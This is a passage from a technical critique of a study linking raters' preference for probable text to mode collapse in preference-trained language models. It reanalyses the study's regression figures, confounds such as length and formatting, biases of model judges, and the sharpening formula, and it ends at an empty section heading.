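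These numbers are the same in the anonymous manuscript that Zhang and colleagues submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference and in the preprint they last revised on 10 October 2025. Another conference, ICML, accepted the paper for 2026. The abstract there repeats the claim about preference data and mentions no new test of it.

### What an α of 0.57 means

An odds ratio of 1.42 per standard deviation means that the odds of winning rise by a factor of 1.42 when the gap grows by one standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues do not report the standard deviation itself, but it follows from the other two numbers:

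standard deviation = ln(1.42) / 0.569 = 0.62 nats per token

The GLM figures give 0.59. Differences of this size are ordinary between two pieces of text. A standard deviation of 0.62 corresponds to an average gap of about 0.49 if the gaps follow a bell curve. In the pairs of very short stories that Nik Khah and Bahreini used, the average gap was between 0.30 and 0.45 nats per token.

If two responses are equally correct but one is a standard deviation more likely than the other, the odds of 1.42 give the more likely response a 1.42/2.42 chance of winning, or 59%. With GLM, the chance is 60%. If the two were equally likely, each would win half the time, so being one standard deviation more likely raises a response's chance of winning by 9 or 10 percentage points.

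Zhang and colleagues describe the same result as "a 17-19 percentage point increase in win probability", right after giving the odds ratio per standard deviation. The increase is for a change of two standard deviations, from one below the rival to one above it, though a reader could easily take it for the gain from one. It is the difference between the more likely response's 59% chance of winning and its rival's 41% chance.

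The next table applies the Llama estimate to gaps of other sizes.

| Gap (nats per token) | Odds for the more likely response | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 1.19 | 54% |
| 0.62 | 1.42 | 59% |
| 1.00 | 1.77 | 64% |
| 2.00 | 3.12 | 76% |
| 3.86 | 9.00 | 90% |

Assuming again that the gaps follow a bell curve, the more likely response should win about 57% of the time across all equally correct pairs. This effect is real but modest, and press coverage has exaggerated it. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses* reported that human raters "almost always picked" the answers the base models ranked as most likely. To win even 90% of the time, the more likely response would need a lead of 3.9 nats per token, which is more than six standard deviations and a gap that hardly any pairs could have.

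Comparing α with 1 also helps to judge its size. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) simulates raters with a length-normalised version of the Luce choice rule, in which the chance of preferring response A is a logistic function of the difference in per-token log-likelihood between the two responses. This is the regression above with α fixed at 1 and quality equal. If the tokens of one response are on average twice as probable as those of the other, a simulated rater picks it two times in three. With the HelpSteer raters' α of 0.57, the chance is 60%, which places them a little over halfway between ignoring probability (α = 0) and choosing in proportion to it (α = 1).

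It is risky to conclude from a higher α that one dataset's raters are more biased than another's, because α also depends on how consistent the raters are. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a fixed amount of randomness, so if raters score carelessly, the regression can account for this only by shrinking every coefficient. A careful group with a weak preference for probable text could therefore have the same α as a careless group with a strong one.

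### The result on all 28,283 pairs

With all the pairs included and correctness added as a variable, α falls to 0.46 with Llama and 0.49 with GLM, but the odds ratios rise from 1.42 to 1.80 with Llama and from 1.47 to 1.83 with GLM. Zhang and colleagues call these effects "similar but slightly smaller", which is true of α but not of the odds ratios.

The two facts are compatible only if the gaps are much more spread out in the larger set. Repeating the calculation for that set gives a standard deviation of 1.29 nats per token with Llama, about twice the earlier figure. Since the larger set presumably includes the 6,874 equally correct pairs, the remaining pairs must have a standard deviation of about 1.4. A gap of 1.4 nats per token means that the tokens of one response are, on average, about four times as probable as those of the other. Such gaps could arise if the less correct response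 is often garbled, off the subject or only a few words long. Zhang and colleagues may also have standardised the two sets differently. Publishing the standard deviations would show which explanation is right.

It is safer to compare the values of α, which do not depend on the spread. Per nat, raters favour probable text about as strongly in the full set as in the equally correct pairs, or slightly less. The odds ratio of 1.80 is therefore not evidence of a stronger bias.

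The paper does not report the larger regression's coefficient on correctness. Dividing that coefficient by α would show how many more nats per token of log-likelihood make up for losing one point of correctness on the five-point scale. Without it, readers can't tell how much typicality matters compared with correctness.

### Counting wins in four more datasets

For their other test, Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 pairs of responses from each of four preference datasets and scored them with five base models. They then measured how often the preferred response had the higher likelihood, which they call the typicality bias rate. This rate would be 50% if preference and likelihood were unrelated. In describing the test, they do not say whether they used the total likelihood or the per-token average, which could matter a good deal where the responses differ in length.

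The datasets are OpenAI's TL;DR, in which people compared summaries; UltraFeedback, a general set of chatbot responses; HelpSteer2; and Skywork, a compilation from several sources. The rates, in per cent, were:

| Base model | TL;DR | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.4 | 57.5 | 57.8 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.6 | 59.0 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2 | 58.0 | 56.2 | 58.8 |
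| Gemma-3-27B | 54.3 | 60.2 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.4 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 59.6 |

All twenty rates are above 50%. Zhang and colleagues report margins of 4 to 12 percentage points, but the margins in their chart range from 1.6 to 11.7. The two margins below 4 points are both on TL;DR and come from the smallest models.

With 2,500 pairs, the standard error of a rate near 50% is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 2,500, or 1 percentage point, so the 95% margin of error is about 2 points. For Qwen3-4B on TL;DR, the interval runs from 49.6% to 53.6%, which is compatible with no preference. For Gemma-3-4B, it runs from 50.4% to 54.4% and only just excludes 50%. The other eighteen rates are clearly above chance, but they are not independent, because the five models scored responses from the same four datasets.

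Zhang and colleagues also write that larger models show higher rates. This is nearly right within a model family. Llama-3.1-70B has a higher rate than Llama-3.1-8B on all four datasets, and Gemma-3-27B has a higher rate than Gemma-3-4B on three and ties with it on Skywork. The pattern fails across families on HelpSteer2 and Skywork, where Qwen3-4B, one of the two smallest models, has the highest rate.

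Many of the differences between models are also too small to be strong evidence. Even if two models scored the same 2,500 pairs and disagreed about only a tenth of them, the margin of error on the difference between their rates would be about 1.2 points, about twice the 0.6-point advantage of Gemma-3-27B over Gemma-3-4B on HelpSteer2.

### Whose preferences, and for what

The chart's caption refers throughout to the "human-preferred" response, but GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in their list of datasets, where they also describe Skywork as "hybrid". *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows that little of Skywork comes from people. Of its 81,973 pairs, the reward model ArmoRM labelled 73% and GPT-4 another 10%. A further 8% come from a safety dataset in which Liu and colleagues chose the preferred response by rule, favouring a refusal if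 the request is harmful and an answer if it is not. The remaining 9% are HelpSteer2 pairs, so Skywork is not fully independent of the HelpSteer2 column either.

That leaves TL;DR and HelpSteer2, the two datasets with human labels, as evidence about people. Averaged over the five base models, the rate is 53.8% on TL;DR and 58.6% on HelpSteer2, against 58.8% on UltraFeedback and 59.9% on Skywork. The lower rates on the human-labelled datasets don't show that people are less drawn to probable text than AI raters are, because the tasks differ as well as the labellers. A claim about a human tendency should rest on the human-labelled datasets, and their rates differ by almost 5 points.

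AI raters cannot simply replace human ones in this test. Nik Khah and Bahreini ran a comparable regression with small language models as judges. They showed pairs of stories to seven versions of two 7-billion-parameter models and regressed the probability that each judge preferred a given story on the gap in per-token surprisal, controlling for length. The base version of OLMo-2 favoured the more predictable story by 5.7 percentage points per nat. Only its 95% interval excluded zero, and the three judges in the Zephyr family leaned slightly the other way. By comparison, an α of 0.57 corresponds to about 14 points per nat when the gap is small. Short stories are not HelpSteer tasks and these judges are much weaker than GPT-4, but the preference for predictable text evidently varies from one rater to another.

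The more serious limitation is that the count does not control for correctness. Half of the ArmoRM-labelled pairs in Skywork are mathematics problems, where one answer may be right and the other wrong. HelpSteer2's responses come from six language models and human writers, and a better writer may produce text that is more helpful and more probable. In either case, the preferred response would have the higher likelihood more than half the time even if no rater cared about typicality.

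Zhang and colleagues explain that they could not repeat the regression because most of these datasets lack separate labels for correctness and helpfulness. HelpSteer2 has both, but their correlation is 0.94, up from 0.85 in the original HelpSteer (*HelpSteer2*, 2024), so few pairs would have equal correctness and different helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues could still have run a regression on all the pairs with correctness as a variable, which would have been a useful check on the original α.

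Zhang and colleagues present the same chart, with the same twenty numbers, in the ICLR manuscript and the October preprint, but interpret it differently. In the manuscript, they call the rate an agreement rate and conclude that base models lean towards the responses people prefer even before any training on preferences. In the preprint, they treat the numbers as evidence that annotators lean towards probable text. A count of matches between preference and likelihood is equally consistent with both interpretations. If good answers are common in the training data, a base model will give them high probabilities, and raters who care only about quality will appear to favour likely text.

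## Ruling out other explanations of the preference

Zhang and colleagues matched responses on correctness to rule out quality as an explanation. Even so, a positive α shows only that the more probable response tended to win. Raters may have preferred something that correlates with probability, such as clearer writing, greater length or tidier layout. The sampling method can also raise or lower α.

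### Quality that the correctness score misses

Suppose raters don't care about probability at all, but more probable responses are also slightly better in some respect that the regression leaves out. Suppose too that this leftover quality, measured in log-odds of winning, rises on average by s for each extra nat per token. The regression then credits the effect to probability:

estimated α ≈ true α + s

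An s of 0.57 would account for the entire estimate with Llama. This would require a response one standard deviation more probable than its rival to be better by only 0.35 in log-odds.

Responses matched on correctness can still differ in coherence, complexity and verbosity, which HelpSteer also rates. These ratings add little beyond correctness across the whole dataset, but they could matter more in the matched pairs, where the correctness score can't explain which response won.

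An easy check is to add the differences in the three ratings to the regression and see how far α falls. A large fall could mean that coherent responses really are more probable, or that raters gave high coherence scores to text that was merely easy to read. In the second case, the ratings contain part of the bias that the regression is supposed to measure, and controlling for them hides that part.

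Correctness scores have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people judge text more truthful when it is easy to process. If HelpSteer's raters did this, a less probable response would have to actually be more accurate than its rival to get the same correctness score. Raters who then rewarded that extra accuracy in their helpfulness scores would lower α.

Tasks with checkable answers avoid this difficulty. If two programs pass the same tests, or two solutions to the same equation are both valid, researchers can treat them as equally correct without relying on a rater's five-point score. The responses can still differ in how well they explain the answer.

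### Length and formatting

When log-likelihood is averaged per token, a preference for longer text can look like a preference for probable text. A preference for lists may look like one too, because a base model given items 1 and 2 can easily predict the line break and the "3." that follow.

Length is hard to separate from quality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of assessing the quality of texts, the output designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs that people judged. People chose it 66.9% of the time. Twelve of the annotators later judged pairs they had seen before, now with the lengths reversed, and gave 300 judgements in all. If p_before and p_after are the shares of choices that went to the better output, a simple model splits the preference into a length part, L, and a quality part, Q:

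L = (p_before − p_after) / 2

Q = (p_before + p_after) / 2 − 0.5

If the share were, hypothetically, 70% before the lengths are reversed and 60% after, length would contribute 5 percentage points and quality 15. This calculation assumes that reversing the lengths changes nothing else. As *JudgmentBench* acknowledges, the longer text may contain more useful analysis, and regenerating a text to a target length may change its quality.

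*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used controlled rewrites to test length, formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions in a pair were therefore rewrites, so any other changes the model tends to make should largely cancel. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Averaged over the five features, the strength of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at 0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

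Lists were the exception, because people largely agreed with the preference models, meaning reward models and chatbots used as judges. These models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time. The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in only about 15% of these pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Formatting is therefore a serious rival explanation for a preference among human raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork and found that when only one response used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. Models supplied most of Skywork's labels, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these as human choices.

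Simple features also help predict human choices in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gave reward models four extra inputs: response length, signs of a refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt. The models' area under the curve rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Each feature had a weak effect alone, and much of the influence came from combinations of features.

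Controlling for one feature at a time can therefore mislead. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the overconfidence and lower accuracy to features that correlate with length and that the reward model also rewards.

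Similarly, if a regression includes length but not formatting, part of the effect of formatting will show up in the coefficients of correlated variables, possibly including α. Researchers should include length, lists, headings and bold type in the same regression. They can also repeat the analysis on pairs of nearly equal length, and again after removing the formatting marks from both responses before scoring them.

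### Responses drawn from one trained model

All four HelpSteer responses to a prompt came from the same model. If its developers had already trained it on preferences, that training selected for responses with high rewards. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda et al., 2024) shows how this selection links reward to base-model probability.

Let p(y) be the base model's probability for response y, q(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward that developers used in training. Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from the base model, and β is the strength of that penalty. The ideal result of such training is:

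q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response can be common in the trained model's output because the base model already made it likely, because its reward is high, or both. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

log p(y) = log q(y) − r(y) / β + log Z

Now take a large collection of N responses from the trained model. The average of log q(y) settles near a constant, and the chance that it misses the constant by more than a given amount shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. That leaves:

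average log p + (average r) / β ≈ constant

So a collection with a higher average reward has a lower average log-probability under the base model. Tan and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with RLHF for helpfulness. They generated responses under 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature, which controls how often unlikely tokens appear. Average log-probability and average reward correlated at −0.93 across collections. Each collection contained 200,000 resampled responses, so averages from the same combination hardly vary, and most of the spread must come from differences between combinations.

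Across single responses, however, the rank correlation was positive, at 0.38. The two results are compatible because the equation for q(y) does not by itself create a trade-off between log p and r across single responses. If log p and r were unrelated among all possible responses, they would also be unrelated in the trained model's output, because each response's weight is the product of a factor that depends on p and one that depends on r. Tan and colleagues think the positive correlation probably arises because the reward model gives helpful responses higher scores and the base model's training data included similar helpful text.

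The estimate of α depends on pairs of single responses. For responses A and B to the same prompt, subtracting one equation from the other gives:

gap in log p = gap in log q − (r(A) − r(B)) / β

If A and B are about equally probable under the trained model, the first term on the right is close to zero, and the response with the higher reward has the lower base-model probability. This can happen when the sampling method keeps only the trained model's most probable responses, since these have similar log q. Raters who share the reward model's standards would then appear to dislike probable text, and α would be too low.

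The gap in log q can also be large. A trained model's less probable responses may mostly be mistakes and have low rewards too. If the gap in log q is larger than the reward term, the better response is also more probable under the base model, and α would be too high even if raters cared only about quality.

The downward push is probably small for long responses. If, hypothetically, the reward difference were 1 and β were 0.1, the reward term would be 10 nats, or 0.05 nats per token for a 200-token response. By comparison, the standard deviation of the gap in the matched HelpSteer pairs was 0.62. Also, the equation applies to the trained model's own base model and the reward used in its training, whereas Zhang and colleagues used unrelated base models and new raters.

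To check for selection, a researcher can estimate α separately for responses written by people, by base models and by preference-trained models. Preference training cannot have selected the first two groups, so similar values of α in all three would count against selection as the explanation. Researchers should avoid averaging responses by model or temperature before relating likelihood to preference, since Tan and colleagues' correlation changed sign when they averaged this way.

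### Human raters and model judges

When models supply the preference labels, α describes those models' preferences. Early studies found that models favoured predictable text more than people did. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) used SummEval, a set of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries of each. Experts had already rated every summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the summaries too, then averaged the perplexity of the summaries that received each rating.

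| Quality rated | GPT-4, rating of 2 | GPT-4, rating of 5 | Experts, rating of 2 | Experts, rating of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Consistency | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |

Between coherence ratings of 2 and 5, perplexity falls more than six times as much for GPT-4 as for the experts. For fluency, the two drops are nearly the same. The main difference is therefore that predictability affected GPT-4's scores for coherence and relevance more than it affected the experts' scores.

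Part of the pattern comes from the source articles rather than the summaries. Articles whose summaries GPT-4 gave its top coherence rating were also more predictable, with an average perplexity of 6.51, against 8.32 for articles whose summaries it rated 2. For the experts' ratings, the two averages were almost equal. All 16 summaries of an article share the same source, so a preference among them cannot explain this difference. Comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt avoids this problem.

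*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first released in 2024) used such pairs, with data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers to a question. The paper first measured self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

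To test whether predictability caused the preference, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often model judges and people chose the first answer. Four of six open models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of the judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was their own. In later tests, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did.

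GPT-4 was left out of this analysis because its perplexities were not available, so this explanation was not tested on the judge with the strongest self-preference. The comparison with people is also uneven, because each judge's choices were compared with its own perplexities, while people's choices were compared with a model's perplexities, which are only a rough guide to what people find familiar.

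Predictability seems to explain only part of what judges prefer. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between answers in different languages. Judges' preferences correlated with the difference in log perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same perplexity difference, the judge M-Prometheus-14B was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

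Self-preference also remains when the judge's own answers and other models' answers are similarly predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) had judges decide whether responses met specific criteria. It measured how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures, divided by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 on a programming benchmark and 1.03 on a medical one. Pombal and colleagues consider the ratios at higher perplexities unreliable because few of the judges' own outputs fall in that range. On the programming benchmark, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they did not.

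Much of the self-preference in earlier studies may come from the judge's difficulty with the questions rather than a preference for its own writing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that those studies look at questions the judge got wrong, where it may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the substitute just as often, it is not favouring itself.

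Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave the substitutes. Some larger models still showed a clear bias with the control. Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 62.0 points to 19.3.

Roytburg and colleagues' result suggests another way to get a positive α from model-labelled data, although they did not measure perplexity. A judge that can't identify the right answer may rely on surface features such as smooth wording. Researchers can test this by estimating α separately for prompts that the judge answers correctly and prompts that it gets wrong. If α is much larger in the second group, the judge is probably relying on predictability when it can't identify the right answer. Whatever the cause, the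 judge's preference for predictable text affects the labels, and a reward model trained on them can learn it even if no person shares it.

### Predictable writers and steady judges

If preference training makes models write more predictably, it might also make them prefer predictable writing when they act as judges. In September 2026, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training. In both families, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a base model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of ranked answers. One family, OLMo-2, has a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

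Each of the seven versions wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts. Nik Khah and Bahreini scored the stories with the other family's base model to measure how predictable the writing was at each stage. Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Since base models can't follow instructions, the judging prompt ended just before the answer, and Nik Khah and Bahreini compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, averaging over both orders of each pair.

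They also checked that each judge could recognise a story, because its preference would mean little otherwise. Each judge compared 60 intact stories with copies whose words were in random order. To pass, it had to prefer the intact story at least 80% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval entirely above 50%.

| Version | Surprisal per token of its stories | Preference for the predictable story (points per nat) | Chose intact story as "better" | Chose intact story as "more creative" |
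|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 nats | 5.7 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 9.2% lower | 4.8 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 7.0% lower | 6.4 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | 6.9 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 nats | −2.4 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | 24.9% lower | −2.3 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | 24.0% lower | −7.6 | 98% | 40% |

The writing became 7 to 25% less surprising per token, nearly all of it during SFT, before any training on preferences. The judges' preference for predictable stories barely changed. The table shows their preferences on the question of which story is better, which every judge passed. The largest growth was in OLMo-2, from 5.7 to 6.9 percentage points per nat. Since the average pair differed by about 0.4 nats, this adds only half a point to the chance of choosing the predictable story. Zephyr's preference fell. The surprisal scores behind these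 results came from the base model of the family that wrote the stories, so that model scored some of its own writing. When Nik Khah and Bahreini used the base model of the judge's family instead, the largest growth was 1.6 points per nat, in Zephyr's DPO version.

Ten prompts are too few to exclude a somewhat larger change. Nik Khah and Bahreini estimated how large it could be by resampling the prompts 5,000 times and recalculating the difference between each trained judge and its base model. The upper 95% bound on the growth was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs with the widest gaps. OLMo-2's base model favoured the predictable story by only about 2.6 points in an average pair, so that preference could have doubled with training. With so few prompts, the true bound may be higher.

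When asked about creativity, every trained judge failed the check, and Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". A study that used this judge to rate creativity could find a strong preference against probable text that was unrelated to taste in stories.

The direction of each judge's preference is also uncertain. The two stories in each pair came from different training stages, and models from later stages write more predictably, so a preference for predictable text is hard to distinguish from a preference for the later model's writing. When Nik Khah and Bahreini added the difference in stage to the regression, some of OLMo-2's preferences changed sign. They therefore claim only that they found no growth in the preference for predictable stories.

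These results weaken the idea that preference training automatically makes a model favor predictable text. They don't settle whether people favor it, or whether much larger judges, such as those that label preference data, come to favor it.

### Changing only the likelihood

The most direct test would be to show raters two versions of a response that say the same thing equally well but differ in likelihood. For example, "It was a bit long" and "It was a tad long" make nearly the same remark about a film, but a base model should assign the second a lower probability. If raters favoured the more probable version across many such pairs, content and correctness could not explain the preference.

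Good pairs are hard to make. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce them with Zephyr's final model, using three methods:

- **Asking for an unlikely story.** They told the model to write a response with a probability below 10%, much like one of Zhang and colleagues' own prompts. The stories were no less predictable than ordinary ones.
- **Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3.** Surprisal rose by 0.77 nats per token, but quality fell. On a five-point scale for coherence, four of these stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4, while the ordinary stories paired with them all scored 5.
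- **Pairing ordinary stories that happened to differ.** The average gap was only 0.18 nats. In the four widest pairs, two of the less predictable stories scored 1 and 2 because their plots contradicted themselves.

Nik Khah and Bahreini scored the stories themselves, without knowing which story was which. In six of the eight pairs they read, they thought the more predictable story was better. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates the problem of unmeasured quality, because a rater with no preference for familiar text could have made the same choices on quality alone. The researchers did not show these pairs to any judge.

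Rewriting a finished response gives more control than generating a new one, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' method could be adapted for this. A writer or a language model would produce a more probable and a less probable wording of each response, with the same claims in the same order, the same layout and nearly the same length. Two unrelated base models would both have to assign the higher probability to the same version. One group of people would then check that the versions match in meaning, accuracy and clarity, and a second group would choose between them without seeing those checks.

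Clarity will be the hardest to match, because rare wording can be difficult to understand. A few comprehension questions would show whether readers found one version harder. If they did, they might have preferred the other version because it was clearer.

The study would also need enough judgements to detect a small preference. With an α of 0.57 and a gap of 0.3 nats per token, the more probable version should win about 54% of the time. Detecting that with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 1,100 independent comparisons. With a gap of 0.62 nats, the expected win rate rises to 59% and about 250 comparisons would be enough, but larger changes in wording are more likely to alter the meaning. The 100 pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used for each feature would be too few for either gap.

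## From the preference to less varied models

Zhang and colleagues measured raters' preference for probable text to explain mode collapse. They put that preference into the standard formula for training on rewards and showed that the trained model should concentrate on the responses that are most probable under the base model. The algebra is sound, but its α multiplies a different quantity from the α they measured. With the measured α, the predicted collapse is much weaker.

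### Deriving the sharpened model

The derivation starts, like Tan and colleagues' equation, from training with a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model. Such training maximises:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference model, which is the base model in Zhang and colleagues' derivation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the responses that π produces. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as π moves towards responses rare under π_ref.

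*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of which π is best. Adding a little probability to response y changes the objective at the rate r(y) − β × (log π(y) − log π_ref(y) + 1). At the optimum this rate is the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would improve the result. Solving for π gives the optimum that Tan and colleagues used, here in logarithms:

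log π*(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y) / β + constant

The next step is to replace r with quality plus α times the log-likelihood. The noise joins the constant:

log π*(y | x) = (1 + α/β) × log π_ref(y | x) + r_true(x, y) / β + constant

Taking exponentials gives the form in which Zhang and colleagues state it:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If two responses are equally good, the quality terms cancel, and the odds between them after training equal their base-model odds raised to the power γ. With α = 0, γ is 1 and the odds don't change. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this holds however small β is. With a positive α, training raises the odds of whichever response the base model already made more likely. Zhang and colleagues call this a tie-breaker.

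Suppose a base model gives one of 99 equally good jokes about coffee a probability of 2% and each of the others 1%. With an α of 0.57 and an illustrative β of 0.1, γ is 6.7. After training, the 2% joke is 2^6.7, or about 104, times as likely as any other joke. It makes up just over half of the trained model's output, which looks a lot like mode collapse.

### A total in the formula, an average in the data

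The formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response, but the HelpSteer regression used the average per token. For a response of n tokens, the reward that the regression actually estimated is:

reward = quality + α × log-likelihood / n + noise

If all the responses have the same length, the exponent becomes:

γ = 1 + α / (nβ)

Zhang and colleagues do not make this conversion, so the figures below are newly calculated from their published α. They keep α at 0.57 and β at 0.1.

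| Calculation | γ | Two answers at 60% and 40% become | The favourite joke goes from 2% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference ignored | 6.7 | 94% and 6% | 51% |
| Responses of 20 tokens | 1.29 | 63% and 37% | 2.4% |
| Responses of 200 tokens | 1.03 | 60% and 40% | 2.0% |

Zhang and colleagues' example model kept repeating a joke of roughly 20 tokens about a coffee that got mugged. At this β, the measured preference is far too weak to explain the repetition.

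The coefficient of 0.57 can't also apply to the total log-likelihood. A gap of one standard deviation, 0.62 nats per token, adds up to 124 nats over 200 tokens. Multiplying that by 0.57 gives log-odds of about 71, so raters would practically never choose the less probable response. In the regression, they choose it about 41% of the time.

With unequal lengths there is no single exponent, because each response has its own n. Of the two replies about the film, the base model gives "It was a bit long." about 47 times the probability of the version that adds "but I enjoyed it". But the longer reply's average log-likelihood is higher by 0.30 nats per token, and the reward favours it. If the replies are equally good, training lowers the odds for the shorter one to about 8.5 to 1, so here the preference for "typical" text makes the output more varied.

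An exponent close to 1 can still matter for long responses, because their total log-likelihoods differ so much. Suppose half of a base model's stories are of a predictable kind and half are of a less predictable kind, with a gap of 0.3 nats per token, the low end of the averages in Nik Khah and Bahreini's pairs. Training multiplies the odds of the predictable kind by exp(0.57 × 0.3 / 0.1), or about 5.5, so the split goes from 50/50 to about 85/15, whatever the length of the stories. This reduces variety noticeably by shifting the model towards one kind of story. Stories with the same average log-likelihood keep their odds relative to each other, so this effect alone would not make the model tell one story over and over.

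The easiest way to settle the size of the effect is to repeat the regression with total log-likelihood and length as separate variables. The coefficient on total log-likelihood could then be used directly as α in γ = 1 + α/β.

### Smaller penalties and imperfect training

The best reply on Zhang and colleagues' behalf is that 0.1 may be the wrong β. *PrAg-PO* (2026), which trains models on mathematics, gives 0.04 as the original setting in the training library TRL and treats it as a strong penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues use 0.001 as an example of a weak one. The measured α would then give these exponents:

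| β | γ, difference ignored | γ, 20 tokens | γ, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.29 | 1.03 |
| 0.04 | 15.3 | 1.71 | 1.07 |
| 0.001 | 571 | 29.5 | 3.85 |

Developers may also rescale the rewards. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that the optimum depends on the reward and β only through their ratio. Multiplying every reward by 100 therefore has the same effect as cutting β from 0.1 to 0.001. They add that some recent methods leave out the KL penalty. But those methods, like the one in *PrAg-PO*, mostly train on problems with checkable answers, where the reward doesn't depend on a rater's taste.

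A small β could restore the prediction of severe collapse, but it makes typicality bias less necessary as an explanation, because dividing by β magnifies differences in quality too. At a β of 0.001, an advantage of only 0.01 in reward multiplies a response's odds by e^10, or about 22,000. Hardly any two jokes are that close in quality, so the model would repeat very few of them even if α were zero. Typicality bias would still help determine which ones. An advantage of 0.3 nats per token adds 0.17 to a familiar joke's reward, enough for it to beat a slightly better one.

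Training may also miss the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained bigram models, in which each token depends only on the one before, to produce valid sequences. Such simple models can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. With a weak penalty, nearly all of their output became valid, but its variety fell almost to nothing, and the models moved further from the ideal during training. This happened with all eight random base models tested. Other bigram models came much closer to the ideal, so the objective had led to a needlessly narrow one. A large language model is far more flexible, but if it also falls short of its optimum, γ could understate the collapse.

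The choice of reference model is a further complication. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that it is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not the base model. The formula for equally good responses of n tokens is then:

log π* = log π_SFT + (α / nβ) × log π_base + constant

Raters' taste still pulls the model towards text the base model makes likely, but it starts from whatever variety SFT has left.

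### Collapse without typicality bias

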